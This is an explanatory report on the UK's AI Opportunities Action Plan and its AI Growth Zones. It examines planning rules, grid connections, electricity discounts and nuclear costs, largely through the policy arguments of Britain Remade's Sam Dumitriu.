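# Sam Dumitriu on the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan and AI Growth Zones

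## What did the government promise, and who is Sam Dumitriu?

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* is a set of 50 recommendations on artificial intelligence (AI) that the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote at ministers' request. Ministers published and endorsed it on 13 January 2025. Clifford proposed creating AI Growth Zones, which are areas the government designates for large AI data centres and where it helps developers get planning permission and electricity. There are now five such zones.

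Sam Dumitriu is Head of Policy at Britain Remade, a group that campaigns for economic growth in Britain, and writes the newsletter Notes on Growth. He works mostly on planning rules, the cost of building infrastructure, and nuclear power. AI Growth Zones involve the same issues, because a data centre is a big construction project that needs a lot of power, and in Britain getting either planning permission or power can take years.

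### Dumitriu and Britain Remade

Dumitriu worked at Westminster think tanks before he moved into campaigning. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Sam Dumitriu* page lists him as a former research director of The Entrepreneurs Network and, before that, head of research and head of projects at the free-market Adam Smith Institute. His subjects at the think tanks included immigration, technology and education, according to The Entrepreneurs Network's *Sam Dumitriu* page. He now develops Britain Remade's policy ideas.

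He also co-founded the group with Sam Richards, a former special adviser at 10 Downing Street, and the grassroots campaigner Jeremy Driver, according to a blog post from the time, *Launch of growth coalition Britain Remade*. Murray, in *'Britain Remade'*, reported the launch for the trade publication BusinessGreen as a campaign for clean energy infrastructure, housing and local transport, and did not list AI among its aims. Britain Remade (2025) now describes itself more broadly, as a campaign to promote economic growth, though housing still takes up much of its output. In August 2025, for example, it calculated that the government would miss its target of 1.5 million new homes by nearly half a million. As a founder who runs policy, Dumitriu presumably has a hand in most of what the group publishes, but it has other spokespeople, and their statements are not evidence of his views.

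In his signed work, Dumitriu typically asks why Britain builds so little and pays so much for it. *Why Britain is building the world's most expensive nuclear plant* examines Hinkley Point C, the nuclear power station under construction in Somerset, which will cost more than four times as much per megawatt of capacity as the average South Korean plant. Flamanville 3 in France is a more telling comparison because it has the same type of reactor and the same builder, the energy company EDF. Dumitriu put its cost at least 25 per cent lower, so a good part of the difference must come from the conditions under which EDF builds in each country.

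He reasons about housing in much the same way. In an article on The Spectator's *Sam Dumitriu* page, he opposed a revival of the Help to Buy scheme by Andy Burnham, now prime minister. He argued that it would subsidise demand when the problem is supply, and that England would need another 5.9 million homes to match the rest of western Europe per head. On Bluesky, he backed the government's decision to abolish the legal duty to consult the public before applying for permission to build major infrastructure.

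### Why AI needs data centres, and what they need

Developers use computing power to train an AI model, running enormous quantities of data through it until it performs well. Every answer the model then gives users takes further computation, called inference. Training and inference can each occupy thousands of specialised chips at once. Data centres are the buildings that house, power and cool these chips.

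The best recent account of British data centres is *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing of 23 November 2026 from the House of Commons Library, which prepares impartial research for members of parliament. The briefing describes warehouse-like facilities on which almost all digital activity relies. Some companies run a data centre for their own use, and others rent space in a shared one. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google build far larger sites, and some centres now specialise in AI.

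A data centre's size is usually measured by the most power it can draw, since that determines how much equipment it can hold. The UK has about 2 gigawatts (GW), or 2,000 megawatts (MW), of capacity, and the government estimates that it will need around 6GW by 2030. Data centres already use about 2.5 per cent of the country's electricity, and the Library expects their consumption to rise fourfold by 2030.

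A developer therefore needs several things in one place. The land must have room for the computer halls, cooling plant and electrical equipment, and preferably for later expansion. The developer also needs planning permission, usually from the local council, although developers of the largest schemes can now choose to have a government minister decide. Cooling may require a lot of water. The electricity supply must be plentiful and steady because the machines run day and night. A 500MW data centre running at full capacity for a year would use about 4.4 million megawatt-hours.

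That much power normally requires a grid connection, meaning the physical link to the electricity network and the right to draw a stated amount from it. Large projects have to queue for one. An AI company also needs planning permission from the council, and a site with only one of the two is of little use to it. Growth zones are meant to settle both together, in places chosen for the purpose.

### What Clifford recommended and what ministers accepted

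The Action Plan divides Britain's supply of computing power into a small "sovereign" part that the public sector owns or allocates, a domestic part that private companies own and run in Britain, and an international part that Britain reaches through agreements with other countries. AI Growth Zones are chiefly meant to enlarge the domestic part. Clifford expected that part to bring jobs, investment and new service businesses, and to give the country some economic security.

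He admitted that nobody can be certain what AI will look like in ten years, but argued that Britain risks more by not investing than by investing. If progress slows, Britain can still use the infrastructure and today's AI. If progress continues and Britain has not invested, others will make the important decisions elsewhere. This is a reasonable case for building something, but it gives no figure for how many data centres Britain needs, and Clifford conceded that there was no precise way to divide the supply among the three parts.

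Recommendation 4 of the plan is to create AI Growth Zones. Clifford suggested that they "could introduce a streamlined planning approvals process" and speed up the supply of clean power. He wanted the government to name at least one zone quickly and to steer investment towards places with spare energy capacity, such as post-industrial towns and coastal Scotland. He proposed piloting the zones on existing government sites, and mentioned Culham Science Centre in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, for its land and power. He also asked ministers to consider central guidance on data centres, a separate planning category for them, and whether they should be eligible for reliefs that encourage private investment.

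The government set out its commitments in a second document of the same date, its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Ministers agreed to recommendation 4 and defined the zones as areas with "enhanced access to power and support for planning approvals". They chose Culham as the first zone, subject to a deal with a private partner, and planned a 100MW data centre there that could grow to 500MW. They promised to start looking for that partner in spring 2025 and to set out by then how they would select further zones, taking account of energy requirements and regional growth. They also set up an AI Energy Council, co-chaired by the technology and energy secretaries, to advise on how to power AI, including with small modular reactors, which are nuclear reactors designed to be built largely in factories.

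The government's response was firmer than the plan on Culham but vaguer on planning. Clifford had suggested a streamlined process for approvals, whereas ministers offered "support" for them, which might mean only advice to a council. In their answer to recommendation 4, ministers did not commit to the separate planning category or to investment reliefs.

### What a zone must have, and what it gets

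Ministers opened applications in April 2025 to councils, regional mayors, data centre developers and energy firms. The conditions appear in the UK government's *AI Growth Zones* (2025) guidance, and the first of them is size. A site must have access to at least 500MW of power by 2030, which the UK government equated to the needs of 2 million homes. The applicant has to prove this with a letter from the network operator confirming a secured connection, or with a credible plan to generate power on the spot. The other main requirements are:

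- at least 100 acres of land available for construction by 2028;
- planning permission, or a deliverable plan to secure it by 2028;
- written confirmation from the water supplier that there is enough water for 500MW of equipment;
- letters of support from the local authorities.

Officials prefer sites that exceed the minimum, are in areas where the grid is less congested, or have room nearby for low-carbon generation.

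The guidance warned that the government's ability to speed up power connections was "extremely limited", and that a site was unlikely to be viable if it mainly needed ministers to bring its connection date forward considerably. This is hard to reconcile with January's promise of enhanced access to power. In mid-2025, officials were largely looking for places that already had electricity or could show where it would come from. Culham did not go through this selection process because ministers had picked it three months before applications opened.

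The government expanded its offer that autumn. In *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), a policy paper of 13 November, it called grid connections the "single biggest blocker" for the zones and promised them priority for connections, cheaper electricity in some regions, and a national team of planning specialists to help councils. Each zone would initially receive up to £5 million to support skills and help local firms adopt AI. Councils in England would keep all the growth in business rates, the property tax on commercial premises, for 25 years, and the government thought this might raise £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site. A new delivery unit would give investors a single point of contact.

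### The five zones

The government has designated these zones so far:

- **Culham, Oxfordshire (13 January 2025).** The plan was for 100MW at first and 500MW later.
- **North East England (17 September 2025).** The zone consists of sites at Blyth and at Cobalt Park, near Newcastle. In the UK government's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*, ministers expected it to reach 1.1GW within six years.
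- **North Wales (13 November 2025).** Ministers announced it together with the autumn package, in a statement on the UK Parliament's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) page, and forecast 3,450 local jobs.
- **South Wales (20 November 2025).** Several sites lie along the M4 motorway between Newport and Bridgend. The UK government's *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment* puts their potential at more than 1GW by the early 2030s.
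- **Lanarkshire, Scotland (29 January 2026).** The British company DataVita is to build it with CoreWeave, an American provider of computing for AI. The ministerial statement, the UK Parliament's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update* (2026), gives a capacity of up to 500MW.

Nearly ten months after the Lanarkshire announcement, Clark and colleagues still counted five.

If each of the five zones reached the 500MW minimum, together they would add 2.5GW, more than the UK's entire data centre capacity today. The UK would still be about 1.5GW short of the 6GW the government wants by 2030, unless developers built the rest outside the zones. The plans for the North East and South Wales go well beyond the minimum, but their target dates fall after 2030.

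Ministers advertised up to £30 billion of investment for the North East alone. The investment firm Blackstone had committed £10 billion of this, and the rest was money that future partners might bring. Four months later, in the Lanarkshire statement, ministers expected "at least £28 billion" from all five zones. This lower total probably leaves out the hoped-for partners, since Blackstone's £10 billion, the £10 billion announced for South Wales and the £8.2 billion for Lanarkshire add up to £28.2 billion.

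Job numbers vary just as widely depending on which jobs are counted. Ministers spoke of more than 5,000 jobs in the North East zone, including construction and research jobs. According to Clark and colleagues, the £10 billion campus at Blyth should directly create only 400 full-time jobs on site, because data centres are highly automated.

Planning is devolved, and three of the five zones are in Wales or Scotland, so ministers in London have limited power over planning there. The government changed national planning policy to require councils to give substantial weight to the need for data centres, but the change applied only in England. For the other zones, the UK government could promise only to work with the devolved administrations on planning barriers.

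In January 2026 ministers reported that they had met 38 of the Action Plan's 50 commitments, and said the task for the coming year was to take the zones "from designation to delivery". Opposition to data centres grew in the places where companies wanted to build them. In October 2026 the government published a Data Centre Covenant, a voluntary code under which developers can get help getting a faster grid connection if they meet tests on environmental standards and investment in local skills.

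## What did Dumitriu say about the plan, and is faster planning enough?

Dumitriu does not appear to have published a response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. He did discuss data centres in a newsletter article, *How red tape holds back nuclear power*, which seems to date from autumn 2024, a few months before the plan came out. He argued that Britain could succeed in AI and attract billions of pounds of investment in data centres "if we can bring down nuclear costs". He blamed those costs partly on Britain's nuclear safety regulation and partly on the planning system, which he wanted to be "faster, less onerous, and more certain". On that reasoning, faster planning would help, but AI companies would still need power at a price they were willing to pay.

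On planning, he mostly complains about the work a developer has to do before anyone makes a decision. In the same article he noted that EDF had to produce an environmental assessment of more than 30,000 pages to get permission for Hinkley Point C. In The Spectator he counted seven public consultations between 2014 and 2022 on another nuclear station, Sizewell C. The government has since abolished the legal duty to consult before applying, a change Dumitriu supported. A commentary on the legal news site Mondaq lists it among the reforms now in law or policy. But the duty applied only to projects that ministers decide, and most data centres go through the local council.

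### How a data centre gets permission

A developer in England usually applies to the local council for planning permission. The council publishes the application and asks neighbours and public bodies for comments. According to the law firm Travers Smith's *Planning Data Centres in the UK*, the council then judges the scheme against its local plan and the National Planning Policy Framework, the government's planning policy for England. Large schemes usually also need an environmental assessment. Council officials write a recommendation, and a committee of councillors normally votes on it.

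The process can slow down at any of these steps. In the November 2025 policy paper on the zones, ministers wrote that councils often lack the expertise to assess a large AI data centre. They also accepted that the planning system gave councils no indication that such projects were nationally important, so councils treated them like any other development.

If the council refuses, the developer can appeal. A planning inspector normally decides the appeal, but ministers can take it over. ITPro's *UK government to re-open planning process for two rejected data centers* reports that ministers did this for data centres in Buckinghamshire and Hertfordshire soon after Labour came to power in 2024. In both places there had been concern about the green belt, the land around cities where policy restricts building. Angela Rayner, then deputy prime minister, also approved a green belt data centre in Buckinghamshire.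 According to Paulley, of the law firm Gowling WLG, she agreed that the development was "inappropriate" there but found "a clear lack of alternative sites". The site was already an industrial estate used for scrap metal recycling and vehicle storage.

The developer of a very large scheme can instead ask ministers to treat it as a Nationally Significant Infrastructure Project. England and Wales have had this separate route since 2008. In 2025 the government drafted regulations to add data centres to the commercial projects that ministers can direct into it, according to the law firm CMS's *Powering AI Growth*. Planning inspectors examine the application, and a minister then decides whether to grant a Development Consent Order, which can also cover supporting infrastructure. Ministers say a decision should take around 18 months but often takes longer, so the national route is not necessarily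 quicker than applying to the council. It probably appeals to developers mainly because the decision rests with a minister who wants more data centres, rather than with councillors who answer to local residents.

On either route, opponents can go to court once the developer has permission. In a judicial review, a judge considers only whether the decision was lawful, and can cancel it if it was not. Long judicial reviews have held up more than 30 infrastructure projects since 2008, according to the UK government's October 2025 announcement *Chancellor takes on the blockers to get Britain building*. That is only about two a year, and the examples ministers gave were a wind farm and a road junction. But the number of cases understates the effect, because a developer who fears a challenge has good reason to prepare more documents and consult for longer.

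### What the zones change

A developer in an AI Growth Zone still needs planning permission, but gets more help with the application and a policy more favourable to approval. Travers Smith describes "a strong presumption in favour of granting planning permission" in the zones, and adds that the government's implied backing can reassure investors and lenders.

The national team of planning experts that ministers promised in November 2025 has £4.5 million to spend on advice and grants for councils considering AI data centres. This is a tiny sum next to the cost of the projects, but a council that has never dealt with a data centre may need only a few specialists to get through its first application. Ministers also said they would:

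- protect land in the zones from other development, case by case, so that data centres have room to expand;
- have councils refer relevant applications to them, so that they could "call in" a case and decide it themselves;
- explore cutting the time for a decision on the national route from 18 months to 12.

They called these measures "the floor, rather than the ceiling" of their ambitions.

National policy has since gone further. In November 2025 ministers proposed that councils should give "significant weight" to the zones. According to Clark and colleagues, councils must now give "substantial weight" to the need for data centres in general, rather than to the zones, both when they draw up local policies and when they decide applications. Developers outside the zones should therefore benefit too, which reduces the planning advantage of being in one. Councillors can still refuse a scheme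 if they decide that its harm outweighs the need for it.

For the national route, the government has published a draft National Policy Statement with the criteria for decisions. If the statement establishes that the country needs data centres, developers do not have to prove this again for each site, and inspectors can concentrate on local effects. It was still a draft in late November 2026, a year after ministers promised to consult on it within three months.

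The government is also trying to limit court challenges. In *Getting Britain Building*, a policy paper of 20 May 2026, it said it intended to go further than its earlier reforms. *Further curbs on the judicial review of NSIPs announced*, by the law firm BCLP, discusses two options. The stronger would protect only a narrow group of clean energy projects and would need a vote in the House of Commons. The weaker would cover every project on the national route, including data centres. It would give opponents a period to raise legal objections before the decision was final, so that the minister could correct any mistakes. Anyone who raised a new point in court afterwards would face "significant procedural obstacles", according to *Judicial reviews and nationally significant infrastructure projects*, by the law firm Birketts.

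Neither option would help a data centre that got its permission from a council. On 17 July 2026 the government opened a consultation on extending some of its court reforms to council decisions. The Ministry of Justice's *Judicial Review Reforms Beyond Nationally Significant Infrastructure* proposes, among other changes, reducing the number of times a claimant can ask for permission to bring a case. For most data centres this consultation matters more than the changes to the national route. The Mondaq commentary, however, puts both the national fast track and judicial review reform among the ideas with "less mileage".

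### The case for automatic consent

In late 2024, before Clifford's report, Inference Magazine's *Getting AI datacentres in the UK* proposed a much more radical plan for zones. Applications in its "Special Compute Zones" would be approved by default. Parliament would pass a law designating whole classes of land as zones, including former power stations, former steelworks and ports. A developer would then apply to the technology secretary for the data centre, the nuclear reactors to power it and the transmission lines, all at once. If the minister didn't object within three months, the developer would automatically have permission.

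Normally a council or minister weighs the benefits and harms of each project. Under this scheme Parliament would in effect weigh these once, when it created the zones, and a developer would only have to show that the project met set conditions. For example, the reactor design would need approval from an internationally recognised regulator, and the developer might have to pay into a rewilding fund. A project that met the environmental conditions would not need an environmental assessment.

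The three-month deadline applies to the minister, not to people who want to go to court. Inference Magazine wanted separate limits on legal challenges because it estimated that one could delay construction by roughly two years. Its proposed law would allow challenges only on procedure and stop claimants from asking for an oral hearing after a judge had rejected their case on paper. The magazine also thought a minister's failure to object would be harder to challenge in court than a decision to approve each site.

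The proposal described Dumitriu's analysis of nuclear and infrastructure costs as "instrumental". It also credited his newsletter with drawing attention to the average wait for a decision on the national route, which was 22 months in 2020, and to similar zones for renewable energy in Spain and the European Union. Dumitriu did not write the proposal, and the acknowledgement does not show that he endorsed it. Spain's government let some wind and solar farms skip the environmental assessment if they were in less sensitive areas and the authorities did not object within two months. Inference Magazine cited a report that this doubled the speed of projects. But the exemption covered wind farms below 75MW and solar farms below 150MW, which are far simpler to assess than a nuclear reactor beside a large data centre.

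Ministers adopted little of this. They kept the usual planning routes, without automatic consent or a single approval for the data centre and its power supply. The closest match is with Inference Magazine's suggestion that councils might permanently keep all the business rates from approved projects. Ministers later offered English councils a similar arrangement lasting 25 years.

Others have called for automatic consent since the government launched the zones. According to Workplace Insight's *Britain’s AI ambitions face delays from planning and energy challenges, report warns*, one policy report blamed infrastructure delays on overlapping consents, long consultations and the risk of judicial review. The report recommended a "Building Britain Act" that would give certain types of development in the zones deemed consent, on conditions set mainly by central government. It also recommended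 a single authority to assemble land and coordinate approvals, modelled on the body that prepared the venues for the London Olympics. Because these changes might be politically difficult, it suggested more limited reforms as a fallback.

Automatic consent would save time on individual applications. It would also make the conditions much more important, because officials would have to write them before they knew what anyone wanted to build. Conditions strict enough to satisfy the neighbours might take years to agree, but loose ones would leave residents little say over what was built next door.

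### The objection from local control

Opponents think the government has already gone too far. In *Inside the reality of Britain’s data centre boom*, an investigation for The Lead, Alexander (2026) found that most new capacity would bypass local planning. She argued that ministers had based their policy on industry claims that "don't stand up to scrutiny" and that the largest projects would be fast-tracked past local objections.

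Ministers, by contrast, said in November 2025 that most AI data centres would still go through councils. Both statements can be true, because Alexander was counting capacity and ministers were counting projects. A few huge sites on the national route could hold more computing equipment than dozens of ordinary ones. Residents near a huge site are unlikely to be reassured that the council still decides the small ones.

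The objection covers water and power as well as land. Councils do not run the water supply or the electricity grid, but a planning application is one of the few occasions when residents can question a developer about both in public. People living nearby may well also want a say in whether a data centre generates its own power. The Data Centre Covenant will allow "exceptionally strategic" data centres that meet its tests to do this, for example with gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection.

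Alexander also found that much of the UK's existing data centre capacity is unused. This challenges the main justification for overriding local objections, which is national need. But spare capacity scattered across many buildings can't replace a single 500MW site if a company wants to run one very large AI system. So ministers should have to explain what kind of capacity is short, rather than rely on a national total.

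Bryant, a lawyer who brings environmental cases, argued in *Climate litigation after the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025*, a blog post for Garden Court Chambers, that judicial review is part of delivering infrastructure lawfully rather than an obstacle to it. Bryant asks whether the government is gaining speed through better decisions or through "thinner accountability". The proposal to hear legal objections before a decision is final could speed up planning by improving decisions, provided that opponents have enough time and information to use it.

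Burnham's government has its own difficulty here. The prime minister has made devolution central to his programme, but he has also brought AI policy closer to the centre, with a taskforce whose chair reports directly to him. The zones are caught between the two, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?*

Dumitriu comes closest to answering the local objection in a Spectator article about Anglesey, the Welsh island where the Wylfa nuclear station closed in 2015. He observed that few places actively want a nuclear station, but almost every place that has lost one wants it back. Median full-time pay on the island fell by 14 per cent in the three years after the closure. This is good evidence that a community can value a large industrial site, but it is harder to apply to data centres because Wylfa provided more than a thousand well-paid jobs, far more than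 the Blyth campus is expected to.

### How much time faster planning would save

If ministers cut decisions on the national route from 18 months to 12, a developer would save six months. The court reforms they announced in October 2025 were meant to save about another six months, but only for projects that opponents challenge. The wait for a grid connection can be far longer, up to 15 years according to Inference Magazine. The government expects its November 2025 package as a whole to bring power to the zones up to five years sooner.

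Faster planning makes little difference to the opening date of a site at the back of the grid queue. It matters more where power is already available, as it is supposed to be in the zones, because the planning decision may then be what holds up construction. But power stations, substations and transmission lines need permission too, and delays to them hold up data centres however quickly the council acts. In his article on AI and nuclear power, Dumitriu's complaint about planning was about the rules for building power stations.

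## Can the zones get enough electricity at a competitive price?

A company that wants to build an AI data centre in Britain has to wait for a grid connection and then pay some of the highest electricity prices in Europe. Britain also has to generate the extra power. Solving one of these problems does little for the others. For example, a discount doesn't help a developer who is still in the queue for a connection. Ministers designed the zones to shorten the wait and, in some regions, to cut the price. Their November 2025 package for the zones included no new power stations, and Dumitriu has written far more about power stations than about the queue.

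### The wait for a connection

Around 315 data centre projects in Great Britain, totalling about 73GW, are waiting for a grid connection, and only about 2GW of data centres are connected. Anthony at GridteamAI (2026), in *Britain's data centre boom is a queue*, took the queue figures from a consultation by the energy regulator, Ofgem. Connection offers to all customers waiting to draw power, including factories and housing developments, rose from 41GW in November 2024 to 125GW by June 2025.

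Data centre developers in the queue have requested twelve times the 6GW that the government thinks Britain needs by 2030, so they will probably never build most of these projects. But a project with little chance of going ahead can hold up a serious one behind it. Ofgem's 29 July consultation, *Curate* (2026), proposes charging data centre developers a commitment fee and setting milestones they must meet while they wait.

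In the November 2025 policy paper, ministers promised the zones priority for grid connections. Zones can receive capacity freed up when other projects drop out of the queue, and network operators can reserve capacity for them at particular connection points. These measures mostly change which projects have to wait. Letting developers build their own high-voltage lines and substations could do more, because they would not have to wait for the network operator to build them. Developers could then keep the infrastructure or hand it over, but ministers said only that they were exploring this option. Every data centre project in a zone also qualifies for the Connections Accelerator Service, a team of engineers who look for ways around delays.

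The government has kept adding to these measures. The UK Government's now-closed consultation, *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026), covered curbing speculative applications and prioritising strategic projects. In September 2026 ministers announced Great British Grid, a publicly owned body meant to speed up network construction, according to Enerdata's *The UK launches Great British Grid to accelerate network expansion* (2026). The October Budget included another pledge to fast-track data centre connections. Koopman (2026) pointed out in *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* that projects were meanwhile getting stuck in planning.

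Priority does not guarantee a connection date either. The system operator has cut the wider grid queue from more than 700GW to 283GW. But Anthony at GridteamAI (2026), in *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip*, reported that of the 340 projects furthest along, which had protected connection dates, 210 would have their date or connection point changed.

### What the discounts are worth

Electricity makes up about 7 per cent of the cost of building and running a 1GW data centre in the United States, according to the research group Epoch AI. Dumitriu cites this figure in *Build the grid (and make data centres pay for it)* (20 October 2026) and puts the share at about a fifth at British prices. If all other costs stayed the same, power would cost more than three times as much and the whole project about 16 per cent more. An AI company might accept the extra cost to be near its customers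 or to keep data in the country, but it has a good reason to look elsewhere first.

The government offers relief from high electricity prices mainly to manufacturers. The *British Industrial Competitiveness Scheme*, for example, would exempt eligible manufacturers from some of the policy costs in their bills. The government has instead promised data centres a discount in certain zones, based on where the grid has power to spare. Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more than the lines can carry to customers further south. The grid operator then pays them to switch off and pays gas plants elsewhere to start up. A data centre on the Scottish side of those lines could use the wind power, and ministers want to pass the saving on to it.

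A 500MW campus running at full load all year would use 4.38 million megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity (500MW × 8,760 hours), so each £10 off the price per MWh would save it £43.8 million a year. The maximum discount in the North East, £14 per MWh, would save it £61.3 million a year.

| Region | Maximum discount per MWh | Yearly saving for 500MW at full load | Growth zone in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
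| Scotland | £24 | £105.1 million | Lanarkshire |
| Cumbria | £16 | £70.1 million | None |
| North East England | £14 | £61.3 million | North East |
| Rest of the UK | None announced | – | Culham, North Wales, South Wales |

Culham does not qualify for the scheme because Oxfordshire is not one of the listed regions. A data centre there would use little of the Scottish wind power that the grid cannot carry south. Outside the scheme, a 500MW campus at Culham would pay up to £61.3 million a year more than one at Blyth if their electricity prices were otherwise the same. The two Welsh zones do not qualify either, so the scheme covers only two of the five zones.

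Ministers advertised a saving of "up to £80 million" a year for a 500MW data centre. This is less than the Scottish figure in the table, but would be consistent with a campus running at about three-quarters of full load. At that load, the North East saving falls to about £47 million.

The discount is also small compared with the price gap with the United States. If the campus paid £150 per megawatt-hour, £14 off would cut its electricity bill by about 9 per cent and, on Dumitriu's estimate of electricity's share, its total costs by about 2 per cent. The discounts are due to start in April 2027, subject to legislation, but investors cannot count on them beyond 2030, when the government will review them. Many of the zones' data centres will have barely opened by then.

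The Social Market Foundation's *How to power AI* (2025) recommended going much further and making wholesale prices everywhere reflect local supply and demand. That would give every business in Scotland a reason to use the surplus wind power. The government's scheme benefits only data centres in the zones, which makes it easier to attack. The Scottish Greens' *Labour government must rethink "shameful" discounts for data centres bills* (December 2026) contrasted the discount with the coming rise in household bills. Ministers say that other customers will not pay for the discount, because the money comes from lower payments to wind farms. That is true only if the data centres use power that would otherwise be wasted.

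### Dumitriu on who pays for the grid

Dumitriu thinks data centres could lower everyone else's bills. Much of a bill pays for the grid and other costs that stay the same however much electricity people use. British demand has fallen by 16 per cent since 2000, so those costs are spread over fewer units of electricity. He compares the system to a fast food restaurant that has already paid for its premises and fryer and can charge less for chips if it sells more of them.

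Data centres suit this purpose because they use power steadily, including overnight and at weekends. They also pay the charges that much of heavy industry is exempt from. Dumitriu cites an estimate that reaching 6GW would save consumers around £2 billion a year, or £69 per household, but concedes that British bills would still be among the highest in the developed world. Boswall, the energy analyst behind the estimate, warned in *Data Centres' Dilution Dividend* that Britain was not building fast enough to reach 6GW.

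The argument is strongest where the grid has spare capacity. A data centre that runs constantly adds to demand on cold winter evenings, when demand peaks, and Dumitriu accepts that a higher peak means building more. Researchers writing for the London School of Economics (LSE) noted that new lines and substations often serve a few large private customers while everyone on the grid pays for them. They favour charging data centres for what they need, and Dumitriu's title suggests he agrees. Ministers endorsed the principle in HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published eight days after his article, which says data centres should cover any energy costs they create and help spread the system's costs over more users.

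One way to limit the cost is a "non-firm" connection, where the customer gets power sooner but agrees to let the operator cut the supply for limited periods. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) recommends non-firm connections, along with developer-built lines and on-site generation to cover the shortfall until the full connection is ready.

### How much more power Britain needs

Forecasts of data centres' electricity demand differ considerably. Dumitriu expects it roughly to double by 2030, while the House of Commons Library expects it to quadruple. Oxford Economics' *Powering the UK Data Boom* (2025), a report for the Nuclear Industry Association, forecast a rise from 5 million MWh in 2023 to over 26 million in 2030, more than 9 per cent of national demand. Even that averages only about 3GW. If Britain had 6GW of data centres by then and ran them at full capacity, they would use twice as much.

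In 2005 the government expected electricity demand to grow by 25 per cent over the following two decades, but it fell by 22 per cent. Stephen Thomas, a retired professor of energy policy at the University of Greenwich, gave MPs these figures at the same hearing as Dumitriu in December 2025, and warned against assuming that AI would send demand "through the roof". Dumitriu also says that forecasts of rising demand have been wrong. Thomas concludes that Britain should not commit to huge power stations it may not need, whereas Dumitriu wants to find new customers for the grid it is already building.

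### Why British reactors cost so much

Dumitriu is interested in nuclear power partly because data centres use electricity constantly. In *How red tape holds back nuclear power*, he argued that this demand increases the need for backup in a system that relies on wind and sun. Gas can provide it but is expensive and dirty. Nuclear power is steady and low-carbon, but reactors in Britain cost more to build than most customers would pay.

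In evidence to MPs on 17 December 2025, included in the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Revisiting the nuclear road map* (2025), Dumitriu said a new British nuclear plant costs about six times as much per kilowatt as one in South Korea. His Spectator article *Is Britain finally going nuclear?*, from around the time ministers were deciding whether to fund Sizewell C, put the final cost of Hinkley Point C at £42 billion, 80 per cent more than France's Flamanville 3. That would make the French plant about 44 per cent cheaper, a much bigger gap than the "at least 25 per cent" he has given elsewhere. The figure seems to depend on which estimate he uses, though Britain is more expensive in all of them.

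Dumitriu thinks regulation does more damage indirectly than through the expensive safety and environmental features it requires. When regulators require changes to a design, builders can't repeat what they did on the last plant, so they learn less from it. Suppliers put off investing because a legal challenge might delay the next order, and lenders charge more for the risk. South Korea avoids much of this by ordering ten or more reactors at a time. The safety and environmental features do not explain the gap, he told MPs. For example, the underwater speakers meant to keep fish away from Hinkley's cooling pipes cost about £50 million, roughly a tenth of 1 per cent of the project.

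His main complaint about the safety rules is the ALARP principle, which requires a plant's operators to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". In practice, he wrote in The Spectator, a designer can refuse a safety upgrade only by showing that it would cost ten times more than it was worth. Few companies try to show this. As a reader commented under his newsletter article, ALARP applies throughout British health and safety law, so the dispute is about how strictly regulators apply it to nuclear power.

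Hinkley is Dumitriu's best example and also his most contested. He repeats EDF's claim that it had to make 7,000 changes to the reactor design to satisfy British regulators, which added 35 per cent more steel and 25 per cent more concrete. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) replied that it did "not recognise our regulatory requirements as being the principal factor in these increases", according to a New Civil Engineer article excerpted in Salisbury CND's *US / UK "a golden age of nuclear"*. EDF and the ONR each have an interest in avoiding blame for the overruns, and without an independent breakdown of the 7,000 changes, it is hard to say how much of the extra cost regulation caused.

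### What Dumitriu would change

Across his evidence and articles, Dumitriu supports these reforms:

- **One decision-maker.** He had heard that EDF needed about 160 permits even after it had planning permission, many from different bodies with different standards.
- **A fixed value for radiation risk.** Regulators would compare the cost of a safety feature with an explicit value for the exposure it prevented, as he says they do in the United States.
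- **Designs that already work abroad.** He criticised British regulators for wanting bulky air filters on a Japanese reactor design that had run safely without them.
- **Payments for nature.** A developer could pay into a conservation fund instead of designing its own protection for each species. He contrasted £700 million for protecting fish at Hinkley with about £200,000 for removing a weir, which opened up some 180 kilometres of river to salmon.
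- **Approval by type.** Each new reactor design has to pass a test called regulatory justification, to show that its benefits outweigh the harm from radiation. A decision can take over two years, and he wants ministers to approve similar designs as a group.
- **A long series of orders.** Suppliers would then have a reason to open factories in Britain.

Britain Remade makes a similar case in its *Policy Playbook for Cheaper Nuclear*. A ConservativeHome article promoting the playbook says the filters would have cut the public's radiation exposure by about as much as a person gets from eating a banana. It welcomes a deal under which British and American regulators recognise each other's safety analyses, and calls for Britain to accept analyses from all trusted regulators by default.

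Many of the same ideas appear in the Nuclear Regulatory Review, which a taskforce led by the former competition regulator John Fingleton completed in 2025. Dumitriu told MPs it was "really essential" to implement the review in full. In March 2026 the government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle and promised to implement them by the end of 2027, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. Campaigners could hardly ask for more in a first response, although "in principle" leaves ministers room to weaken the details. The Critic's *How to reverse Britain's nuclear decline* argued that regulatory reform would not be enough without better governance.

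Dumitriu only touched on data centres at the hearing. He said the most interesting way to pay for small modular reactors was to get "some of the US tech giants to pay for decarbonising our grid". He also thought many small reactors should supply their customers by private wire, a cable that bypasses the public grid. The customer would keep a grid connection as backup, but the operator could switch it off at predictable times so it did not add to the grid's costs. A data centre with this arrangement would need much less from the public grid. He was more explicit in The Spectator, where he wrote that technology companies were ready to invest billions in British reactors for their data centres if Fingleton got the reforms right.

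### The objections of Thomas and Parr

Thomas challenged the idea that regulation was the main problem. He told MPs that EDF committed to Sizewell C in 2016 and decided in 2018 that it could not go ahead. Legislation for a new way of financing the plant then took four years to pass, and the government took another three to find investors for about half of it. "Where was planning and regulation in those delays?" he asked. This is a serious problem for Dumitriu's case, but it doesn't refute it. Investors might have come forward sooner if the plant had been cheaper, and Dumitriu blames regulation for much of the price.

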